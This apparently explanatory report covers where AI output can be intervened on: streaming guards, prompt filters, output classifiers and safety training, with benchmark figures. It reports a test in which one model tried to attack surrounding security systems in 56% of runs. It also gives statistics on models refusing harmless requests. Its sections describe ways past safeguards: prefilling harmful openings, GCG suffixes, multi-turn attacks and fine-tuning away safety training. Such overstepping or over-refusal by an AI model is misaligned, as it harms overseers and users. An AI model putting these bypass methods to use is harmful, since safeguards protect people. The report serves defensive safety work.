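# Where to intervene in an AI model's output: during streaming, before generation, after generation, or in training

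## How does a model's answer reach the reader, and where can it be changed?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that responds to a written request (the prompt) by producing text. Some of that text can be harmful, such as instructions for breaking into a computer system, abuse aimed at a person or group, or somebody's private details. Training makes such answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and some users try hard to get them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent.

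Companies that build and run language models intervene at more than one point. They train the model to decline some requests, block some prompts before the model answers, check finished answers, or check answers as they stream to the reader. A check during streaming has to judge an unfinished answer, and it cannot undo the delivery of text already sent.

### From prompt to screen

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. When a request arrives, the serving software first runs the whole prompt through the model, a phase called prefill, and obtains the first token of the answer. It then feeds each new token back into the model to get the next one, until the model produces a special token that marks the end. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes this as the standard process for handling a request.

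Each token depends on everything before it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write the rule as

y_t ~ p(· | x, y_<t)

where x is the prompt, y_<t stands for all the answer's tokens before position t, and p is the model's probability distribution over possible next tokens. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. At token 40, then, token 41 does not exist yet, and no check can inspect it. A check can at most estimate where the answer is heading.

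A provider's server generates answers for many people at once. As *DeltaServe* (2026) describes it, the server runs the model once at each step over a batch of requests and produces one new token for every active request. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) mentions diffusion models as the exception to token-by-token generation. These models typically fill in many positions at once over several passes, so their unfinished answer is a rough draft of the whole text rather than a finished opening.

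The server could wait for the end-of-answer token and send the whole answer at once, which is the default for OpenAI's programming interface (API), according to its *Streaming API responses*. With streaming, the server instead sends the answer piece by piece while the model is still generating it. Services stream mainly to shorten the wait. A model that generates 50 tokens a second needs 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer, and without streaming the user sees an empty screen until it finishes. Streaming shortens the wait to the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and seeing the first piece of the answer. *Towards Resource-Efficient Serverless LLM Inference with SLINFER* (2025) puts the usual requirement for this delay at a few seconds, after which the text should arrive faster than people read, which is about 250 tokens a minute.

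Streaming also helps keep network connections open, since they can time out if no data arrives for too long. Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains that the company's software libraries require streaming for requests that allow very long answers, even if the application only needs the complete message.

The same documentation shows how a streamed answer arrives in pieces. In one example, the model is asked about the weather in San Francisco, and its answer begins with the pieces "Okay", ",", " let", "'s" and " check". In another, a single piece contains most of a sentence, and in a third, a piece consists of the letters "ello frien". The software splits the text without regard to its meaning, so a check that examined each piece by itself would often receive only fragments of words. Checks on streamed text usually group the pieces into larger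 chunks or process the answer again from the beginning each time a new piece arrives.

### The release boundary

The release boundary is the moment when a piece of text leaves the provider's control. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes streaming as a sequence of irreversible release decisions, unlike a moderator's single judgement about a completed document. A filter can correctly recognise a forbidden passage and still fail if it does so just after the provider has sent the chunk that completes the passage.

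A provider cannot take back text it has sent, because the text has been copied to a machine that someone else controls. The provider can stop the stream and, if it also runs the chat window, erase the text displayed there. But it cannot make a person forget what they read or delete a screenshot, and if the recipient is another program, that program may have stored the text or acted on it within milliseconds.

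Frost, who works for a company that sells such filters as part of its product, gives an example. A rule blocks any answer that contains both "color" and "shape" as whole words. The answer arrives in four chunks: "color", "s ", "color ", "shape". After the first chunk, "color" appears to be present, but the second chunk turns it into "colors", which doesn't match. The third chunk supplies "color" as a whole word, and the fourth completes the forbidden pair. A correct filter checks the fourth chunk before forwarding it and withholds it, but by then it has already forwarded the first three. A single letter can change the result of even this mechanical rule, and judgements about meaning are far less stable than a match on two words.

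A server can hold the newest text in a buffer, a temporary store, until it passes a check, while the model keeps generating. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes available to customers of Amazon's cloud business. In synchronous mode, the service holds each chunk of text until the scan is complete. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, and AWS warns that users may receive inappropriate content before the scan catches it. Exposure is the amount of harmful text a reader receives before a check stops the stream.

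All of this happens in the serving path, which carries generated text from the model to the user or application. This report calls that path the transport layer. Network engineers use the same term for protocols, such as TCP, that move data between computers. Those protocols carry text whether or not it is harmful. The checks discussed here operate above them, on the text itself.

### Four intervention points

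An intervention point is a place between training and the reader's screen where someone can block or change output. There are four main ones.

| Intervention point | When it takes effect | What it has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Before anyone uses the model; the effect persists in every answer | The model's whole context: instructions, conversation, and its own answer so far |
| Prompt filter | After the prompt arrives, before generation | The prompt, and no answer |
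| Streaming guard | Repeatedly, during generation | An unfinished answer, often with the prompt |
| Finished-answer classifier | Once, after the last token | All the text of the answer, often with the prompt |

Training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine which tokens it favours, and adds no separate component that could stop an answer, while the other three interventions are external to the model. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call external checks guardrails in *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks, and sort them by whether they act before, during or after the model's processing. They consider it an advantage that guardrails leave the model's weights and core functions unchanged. With a guardrail in place, a jailbreak must get the model to produce harmful content and also get that content past the guardrail.

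A streaming guard and a finished-answer classifier can be the same model run at different times. Yu and colleagues describe a guard by when it runs. A token-level guard runs after every token, a finished-answer classifier runs only after the last one, and their own system runs at the end of each sentence. For an answer of 300 tokens in 15 sentences, the token-level guard would run 300 times, the finished-answer classifier once, and their system 15 times. More frequent checks can stop an answer sooner, but they take more computation, and many of them have to judge an unfinished sentence.

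The classifier that checks the finished answer has the most text to work with, but it fits badly with streaming. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice facing a service that relies on one. The service can either hold back the whole answer until the classifier has finished, which loses the speed that streaming was meant to provide, or display the text as it arrives and accept that unsafe content may be on the screen before the check is complete.

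Models that act through other software have additional intervention points, a term Microsoft also uses in the documentation for its Foundry platform. The documentation lists user input and output for ordinary models. For agents, which can search the web, run code or send messages, it adds the tool call (what the agent proposes to send to another program) and the tool response (what comes back). A tool call has its own release boundary, because blocking the agent's final message doesn't reverse an instruction that another program has already received.

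A single service can intervene at several points, and its users can sometimes tell which one blocked a response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three outcomes. If a request fails the input checks, the application receives an error code. If a classifier intervenes during streaming, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", possibly after some text has arrived. If the model declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, which a program cannot easily tell apart from any other answer.

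### Who can act at each point

Where someone can change a model's answer depends largely on their access to the model. The developer holds the weights and can intervene at every point, including by retraining the model or reading its internal numerical states as it generates. Activation probes are small classifiers that use those states instead of the text. Kavumba and colleagues note that such a classifier is tied to one model and needs access that outsiders seldom have.

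A hosting company runs models, often other firms' models, on its own machines for paying customers. It controls the serving path, so it can filter prompts and answers even if it had no part in training the models. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes one such process. The service evaluates the prompt against the customer's policies. If the prompt fails, AWS discards the model's work and sends the customer's application a prepared message. If the prompt passes, the service evaluates the response, and then blocks it, masks the sensitive parts or returns it unchanged. The host also decides how much of the filtering customers may turn off. Microsoft lets only approved customers turn off the filters for the models it sells directly.

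An application builder, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website, often can only send text to a model and receive text back. The builder cannot retrain the model or inspect its internal states, but can check both the prompts and the answers. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) documents a service that evaluates any prompt or answer without calling a model, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free Moderation API or the builder's own filter. The builder also controls a second release boundary, between the application and its users, and can hold text there after the provider has sent it.

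OpenAI warns that partial answers may be harder to evaluate. When an application requests moderation scores along with an answer, the scores arrive only after the full output is available. A builder who streams the answer to the user therefore learns of a problem from them only after the user has received the text.

One company may fill all three roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. At the other extreme, a developer publishes its weights for download. Whoever runs the downloaded model also runs the serving path and can leave out every external check. Only the effects of training come with the weights, and whoever runs the model can change those too by retraining it.

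### What the checks look for, and how often they are wrong

Most of the effort goes into three groups of risk. The first is dangerous technical help, such as working instructions for a cyberattack or a weapon. The second is abuse, which covers hateful, sexual and violent content and encouragement of self-harm. Microsoft lists all four as risks. The third is leaked personal data, which is often only a few characters long, so a check may repair the answer without stopping it. In one of AWS's examples, the guardrail replaces a customer's name with the placeholder "{NAME}" and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

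Most learned checks produce a score, such as an estimated probability that the text is unsafe, and act when the score reaches a set threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the check catches, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the check wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice of threshold to the provider, and the monitor it presents has a second control for the same purpose, the number of tokens it must classify as harmful before it ends the answer.

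A guard that does well in a test can still raise mostly false alarms in use if the base rate, the share of answers that are harmful, is low. Yu and colleagues report that their guard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, with a false positive rate of 7.41%. Suppose a service with those rates handles 100,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. The guard catches about 90 of the harmful answers, but it also flags 7.41% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 7,400. Only about one in 83 alarms is correct. On a test set in which half the answers were harmful, about 92% of the same guard's alarms would be correct.

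A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets through more harmful answers. If it lowered the false positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 80%, false alarms would fall from 7,400 to about 100, while the number of harmful answers let through would rise from 10 to 20. More than half of the alarms would still be false.

False positive rates also depend on the material being checked. Yu and colleagues' guard wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe answers in one public test set and 15.2% in another. For a streaming guard, the number of checks matters too, since one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer. If each check wrongly flagged harmless text 0.5% of the time and the errors were independent, an answer with 15 checks would have a 7% chance of being interrupted. Real errors are not independent, because every check rereads most of the same text, so the actual chance would be below 7% but still above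 the 0.5% for a single check.

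## What can training the model itself achieve?

Safety training changes which answers a model is likely to write. A trained model can give a general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details, whereas a classifier can trigger a block but cannot write a better answer. Training also needs no separate check at run time, and its effects remain in the weights when they are published. However, its effects are harder to limit to harmful answers than a filter's, because training that makes harmful answers rarer can change harmless ones too. Later training can also undo it.

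### How developers train a model to decline

Developers first train a language model to continue many kinds of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants, such as a harmful request with a refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of that answer more probable given the tokens before it.

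Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's preferences, let the language model write its own answers, and adjust its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the pairs without a reward model. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

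−log σ( β [ log( p(r|x) / p₀(r|x) ) − log( p(h|x) / p₀(h|x) ) ] )

where x is a harmful prompt, r a refusal, h a harmful answer, p the model in training and p₀ the same model before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the differences count. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to its starting point and the harmful answer loses it.

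OpenAI added a written policy to this process for its o1 and o3 models and called the method deliberative alignment. Developers put the policy in the prompt of a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, and instruct the model to consult the policy. They record the reasoning and the answer, discard the examples that a judge model finds unsafe, and train on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it. Generating the reasoning adds some delay at run time, even though no second model is involved.

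### From refusals to safe completions

A model trained to refuse has to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable, and the wording of a request can cause errors. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. The model fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

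OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently, with a method it calls safe completions. The training rewards the model according to the content of its answer. One score, s, runs from 0 for a serious violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Another, h, runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and it counts safe alternatives and well-explained refusals as help. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

Suppose a user asks for restricted information. Full instructions might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without operational detail might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training would favour it.

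The company rewrote its policy to match. Under the old policy, the model refused prompts that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The decision now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods when asked how car thieves work.

OpenAI tested models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Because those two models differ in more than their safety training, Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in that respect, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. In this comparison, safe-completion training improved helpfulness more clearly than safety. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion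 model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%.

Automated grading showed an even larger gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts, more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark by definition, which accounts for part of the difference. GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology prompts were also less severe than o3's, with graders rating 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3.

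*ALTSTEER* (2026) continues in this direction, aiming to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Why the start of an answer is better protected than the rest

Safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two small models with downloadable weights. They took 330 harmful requests and used a jailbroken model to write a harmful answer to each. At every position in these answers, they gave the same preceding text to the safety-trained model and to its base model, the version without safety training, and compared the predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

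D_k = Σ_v p_trained(v | x, y_<k) · log( p_trained(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k) )

The sum runs over every possible token v at position k, and the result is zero if the two predictions are identical. The divergence was high for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower after that, so the safety-trained model predicted the rest of the answer much as the base model did.

The researchers also tried the reverse with the Llama base model, which has no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they supplied "I apologize, but I cannot" as its first words. A model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training can make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers.

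The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the first token's probability to zero, the whole answer's probability is also zero, even if the probability of the rest given that token is still 1. But someone who gets the model past the first token will then receive the rest.

There are several ways to get past it. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can write the opening of the answer and let the model continue, and some commercial interfaces have allowed this too. Researchers call this prefilling, which is unrelated to the prefill phase in which a server processes the prompt. Some jailbreak prompts make the model more likely to open by agreeing, and random sampling of tokens can also produce such an opening.

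Qi and colleagues proposed training on recovery examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off partway and a refusal follows. They fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary ones. The refusal came at the start in half the cases and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens in the rest. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful when the researchers supplied the opening of the answer.

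| Harmful tokens supplied | Original model | After training on recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The remedy was less effective against GCG, an automated method that searches for text to add to the prompt. GCG's success rate on the same set of requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

There are two compatible explanations for why protection is weak later in a response. Qi and colleagues attribute it to the training examples. People don't naturally write refusals that begin with half a harmful answer, and reinforcement learning scores only answers the model generates itself, which seldom start badly once it has learned to refuse. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to a learning signal that fades at later positions, making the training updates there smaller,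 and Lyu and colleagues explain mathematically why the signal fades.

Supervised fine-tuning pushes up a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If it gives a later word 0.99, because the sentence is already plainly a refusal, the push is 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its predictions for those tokens, which measures how much they respond to a small change in the weights, is below C√(2ε) for some constant C. Real text is less predictable, and they treat probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose. Their measurements therefore support a weaker form of the argument, in which later updates shrink but do not vanish.

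Later tests found that models with recovery training are still vulnerable, but further into the answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started models' answers with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. Models trained on recovery examples refused in about 40% of cases after 500 harmful tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused in fewer than 25% of cases after 100. The test counted a refusal only if a typical refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that switched to harmless text without one would count as a failure. Despite the low refusal rates, a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy by reading the models' internal states at an inserted copy of the marker that opens the model's turn.

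A harmful passage can also begin after a safe opening. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful span at a random point in a refusal and found that it could redirect the model even after a long refusal. An outside check on a streamed answer therefore has to keep running after the model begins to refuse. For training, they propose using the worst of several such insertions to teach the model to resist them.

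Other training methods extend the protection. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models as shallowly protected. Its method trains the model to write an explicit assessment and a decision before the answer. The difference between the trained and untrained models peaks near the decision and then fades, which suggests that a wrong decision would leave the answer with little protection.

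### Training a model to abandon a bad start

A model can also learn to signal that its answer has gone wrong. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a special reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the serving software discards the answer so far and keeps only the new one that follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context, where it can help the model write a safer second answer.

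The training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a prompt and an unsafe partial answer and learns to continue with the reset token and a safe answer. The loss leaves out the unsafe part so that the model doesn't learn to write it. Preference training then ranks a reset above the completed unsafe answer, and an uninterrupted safe answer above one with a needless reset. The second stage matters most, since Llama-3-8B reset in 0.2% of safety tests after the first stage and in 49.9% after both.

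On 1,033 harmful prompts, adding backtracking to the same training reduced unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, selected the training examples and graded the results, so the figures could omit any kind of harm it fails to recognise. Attacks that supplied a harmful opening to the Llama model succeeded in 2.6% of cases, down from 85.0%. An automated search for jailbreak prompts still succeeded in 37.0% of cases, down from 84.0%.

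The model reset far more often than it would have given an unsafe answer, so it discarded many harmless partial answers. On the safety tests, users would have waited about one second longer on average for the first usable token, and the system delivered about 12% less useful text in the same time. In ordinary use, the models almost never reset. Developers can make the reset token less likely at run time, and a small reduction removed most of the delay with little loss of safety.

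Streaming complicates the method because Zhang and colleagues discard the rejected text once generation is complete. A service that streams its answer may already have sent some of that text to the user, so a reset can withhold only what is still in the buffer.

Restarting from the beginning is also wasteful when the fault is one phrase in several pages. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains a model to return to any point in the answer and replace the faulty passage. The model has to repeat that passage to identify it, which uses extra tokens. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) shortens the procedure to two tokens, one for the type of violation and one for the distance to step back.

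### Disrupting the states behind harmful text

As a model generates text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an internal state. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train the model so that the states that normally lead to harmful text no longer do. The reasoning is that many different jailbreaks must put the model into similar internal states to produce the same kind of answer, so disrupting those states should work against attacks the developers have never seen.

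The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. On harmful examples, it minimises

max(0, cos(z_original, z_new))

where z stands for the internal state and the cosine measures how far two states point in the same direction. The loss reaches zero when the new state is at a right angle to the old one. On ordinary conversations and correct refusals, a second loss penalises any distance between the two states. Training begins with all the weight on disruption and ends with equal weight on both.

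For Llama-3-8B, the average success rate over ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. When the attack supplied the opening of the answer, the success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. Adversarial training, which trains a model against a particular attack, had lowered the score of the similar-sized Mistral-7B much more, from 7.60 to 6.00.

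A disrupted model may produce incoherent text instead of a clear refusal. Zou and colleagues suggest that a separate detector could recognise the disruption, stop the answer and show the user an explanation. They tested only single exchanges, and the protection carried over poorly to longer conversations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), 54.2% of automated multi-turn attempts against the circuit-breaker model succeeded, though the test covered only ten harmful objectives.

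### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses more harmful requests often refuses more harmless ones too, a failure known as over-refusal. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, circuit breakers raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%, equivalent to 4,000 more refusals per 100,000 requests.

The over-refusal rate depends heavily on the test. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) measured over-refusal of 16.5% for Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers and 39.5% with conventional refusal training. It also counted indirect refusals, in which the model avoids the request without openly declining it. Circuit breakers thus seem to cause more over-refusal than leaving the model unmodified, but less than other safety training.

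Commercial models show the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its coding product much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses harmless requests more often. Sonnet 5 was also slightly easier to mislead by supplying the opening of its response, although most other measures of its behaviour improved.

### How later training wears the protection away

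Customers often fine-tune a finished model for their own task, and this can weaken its safety training even if every example is harmless. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2 model to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Doing the same with Gemma made almost no difference. Someone who wants to remove the safety training can do so quickly. With 100 harmful examples, six updates to the Llama model's weights raised the rate to 87.9%.

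The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing the safety-trained model's predictions for the first five tokens. With this penalty, the harmful rate after summarisation training was 3.2%, and the quality score for the summaries fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. The penalty is useful to a provider that runs fine-tuning for its customers, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights from fine-tuning without it.

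*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) tested the erosion more widely, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on 12 harmless datasets and then posing harmful requests from three collections. Average rates of harmful answers rose from 0.2–5% to 19–31%. The effect varied greatly with the training data. On one collection, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 1.7% of requests after training on competition mathematics and to 85.6% after training on a general instruction dataset.

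Their remedy leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small side network, about 3–4% of the model's size, that reads the model's internal states and scores each prompt. Harmful prompts receive a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual. A second network generates the side network's weights based on how the fine-tuned model responds to 50 sample prompts. Developers train this second network once for each base model, and new fine-tuned versions need no retraining.

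HyperSafe reduced harmful answers to below 1% for all 12 datasets on both models. Llama's average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5%, although its accuracy in sorting news articles fell further, from 94.1% to 90.6%. A competing repair, which retrains the model on a single safety example, reduced Llama's average accuracy to 54.0%. Aliev and colleagues also compared HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a separate 12-billion-parameter classifier, on two prompt collections that neither system had trained on. Llama Guard 4 missed 6.5% and 6.7% of the harmful prompts, while HyperSafe missed almost none.

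These collections are fixed lists of requests, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts to the side network. HyperSafe works as a prompt filter fitted to one model, so it doesn't restore the lost training.

### Testing and releasing a retrained model

Developers need to know how the trained model behaves without its filters, and some publish figures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring add further protection, which matters for the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also gave the models a very difficult hacking task, with the production safeguards inactive, to test whether they would attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of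 the tests and Astra in none.

In September 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. On Anthropic's chat site, safety instructions placed before the conversation improved the model's handling of such requests without changing its weights.

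A change to the weights can affect every answer, so developers repeat a broad range of tests before releasing the changed model. Anthropic tested its September model in seven areas, including harmful requests, agent behaviour, and general abilities such as mathematics and programming. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections. That work covered monitoring and other safeguards as well as the model's training, so the delay doesn't show how long retraining alone would take. Developers can usually update a separate classifier faster, because the model's weights stay the same.

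## What can a filter learn from the prompt alone?

A prompt filter runs before the model has written anything, so it can block a request without having to retract any text. But it has less information than a check on the answer. It reads the user's request, sometimes with the earlier conversation, and predicts whether the model's answer would be harmful.

### From word lists to language models

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words or patterns. Microsoft lets customers attach such a blocklist to a model it hosts, and the service rejects prompts that match an entry. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) explains that a program can apply a list without error, because it can always determine whether a banned phrase occurs in a text. But the phrase may be a poor sign of harm. A word list blocks a historian who quotes a slur, and it lets through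 an insult made of ordinary words.

Some early filters measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Wang and colleagues note that this works against GCG and similar automated attacks, because those attacks add unreadable strings to the prompt. Measuring perplexity does little against a jailbreak written in normal prose.

Many current filters are language models that developers have fine-tuned to classify prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents two, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights. Each returns a verdict, the most likely category of harm and a confidence score. The developers wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and used them to build a collection of about 1.26 million prompts, mostly with the help of other language models. For every harmful subcategory, they generated harmless prompts on the same topic with similar vocabulary. A pair might consist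 of a request for a fake invoice and a request to explain to an accounts team how to spot one. This trains the filter to classify prompts by intent, because vocabulary alone is no longer a reliable guide. The developers also set a separate threshold for each category, so the filter can flag the most dangerous topics more readily than topics with many legitimate uses.

A filter may have to check a long prompt in pieces. HaloGuard was trained on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens, and cutting a longer prompt to fit would leave part of it unchecked. Its developers propose splitting the text into overlapping windows, classifying each one, and flagging the whole prompt if any window looks unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that overlap by half, a 10,000-token prompt takes about four runs of the filter, and each run adds another chance of a false alarm.

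### What a service can do with a flagged prompt

Services usually refuse a prompt that fails the check. Microsoft's service, like Anthropic's, then sends the application an error instead of an answer. Refusing before generation is also cheaper. According to AWS, a customer whose prompt fails the check pays only for that check. If the prompt passes but the answer fails, the customer pays for both checks and for generating the blocked answer.

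A service can also change the prompt and let it through. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) mentions removing personal data from prompts as well as answers. Wang and colleagues describe filters that reword every suspicious prompt to disrupt a possible attack while trying to keep the prompt's meaning. If the meaning shifts, the user gets an answer to a slightly different question.

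The remaining options postpone the decision. A small filter can pass uncertain prompts to a larger one, as HaloGuard's developers suggest, or to a human reviewer. The service can fall back to another model, usually a less capable one. Or it can let the original model answer and set the streaming guard to stop the answer at a lower score than usual. Many more false alarms are acceptable when the prompt filter only triggers closer monitoring than when it refuses the request, because most wrongly flagged users will still get their answer.

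### What the test scores measure

Developers usually compare prompt filters by their F1 score, which combines two rates:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is precision, the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful, and R is recall. The score is low if either rate is low. A filter with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 72 out of 100.

In April 2026, Kavumba and colleagues compared filters on seven public test sets. The 8-billion-weight version of their own guard, StreamGuard, which also judges streamed answers, averaged 88.2. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict, a guard of the same size from the Qwen developers, averaged 86.7. In July, HaloGuard's larger model averaged 92.1 on the same sets. Scores differed widely between the sets.

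| Test set | StreamGuard 8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, loose | HaloGuard 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 77.4 | 75.3 | 80.1 | 84.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.0 | 74.0 | 80.3 | 87.4 |
| Aegis | 88.5 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 88.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 89.2 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 99.7 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 89.5 | 87.5 | 84.4 | 96.2 |
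| Average | 88.2 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 92.1 |

The near-perfect scores on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench show only that the filters recognise plainly harmful requests. These two sets contain no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100. Sets that mix harmful and harmless prompts are harder. Llama Guard 4, for example, scores 98.0 on SimpleSafetyTests and 51.3 on ToxicChat.

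The two Qwen columns come from one model, which sorts prompts into safe, controversial and unsafe. The strict version treats controversial prompts as unsafe, and the loose version treats them as safe. The loose version scores 10 points lower than the strict one on Aegis and 6 points higher on OpenAI Moderation. The people who labelled Aegis evidently drew the line nearer to the strict version, so a filter's score partly measures whether its policy matches the labellers'. StreamGuard scores lower than the loose version on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and Kavumba and colleagues suggest the same explanation. StreamGuard's lead of 1.5 points over the strict version is small compared with these differences. Its developers also trained it on the training portions of three of the seven collections, which may have taught it how those collections' labellers tend to judge prompts.

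Some test labels are doubtful. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their filter's apparent errors and blamed the label in 51.5% of them. Most of these were prompts labeled harmful that the reviewers did not consider harmful, such as "Write a plan for world domination". *GLiGuard* (2026) reports doubtful labels in the other direction too, where prompts were labeled safe but a filter was arguably right to flag them. In both cases the developers were evaluating their own filter, and HaloGuard's reviewers used the policy they had trained it on. Still, both reviews attribute part of the measured error to disagreement about policy.

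A good English score may not carry over to other languages. HaloGuard's smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts in the English tests, but 68.5% in a group of South Asian languages that includes Hindi and Bengali, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The score also doesn't carry over to real traffic, where harmful prompts are rarer, so most flags are false alarms. With the English error rates and one harmful prompt in every 1,000, the F1 score would be about 4 out of 100.

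### Why the prompt is not enough

Another prompt that HaloGuard's reviewers thought a test set had wrongly labelled harmful was "Tell me a joke about men". Whether the result is harmful depends on the joke. The risk of a prompt x is an average over the answers the model might give:

risk(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) · H(x, y)

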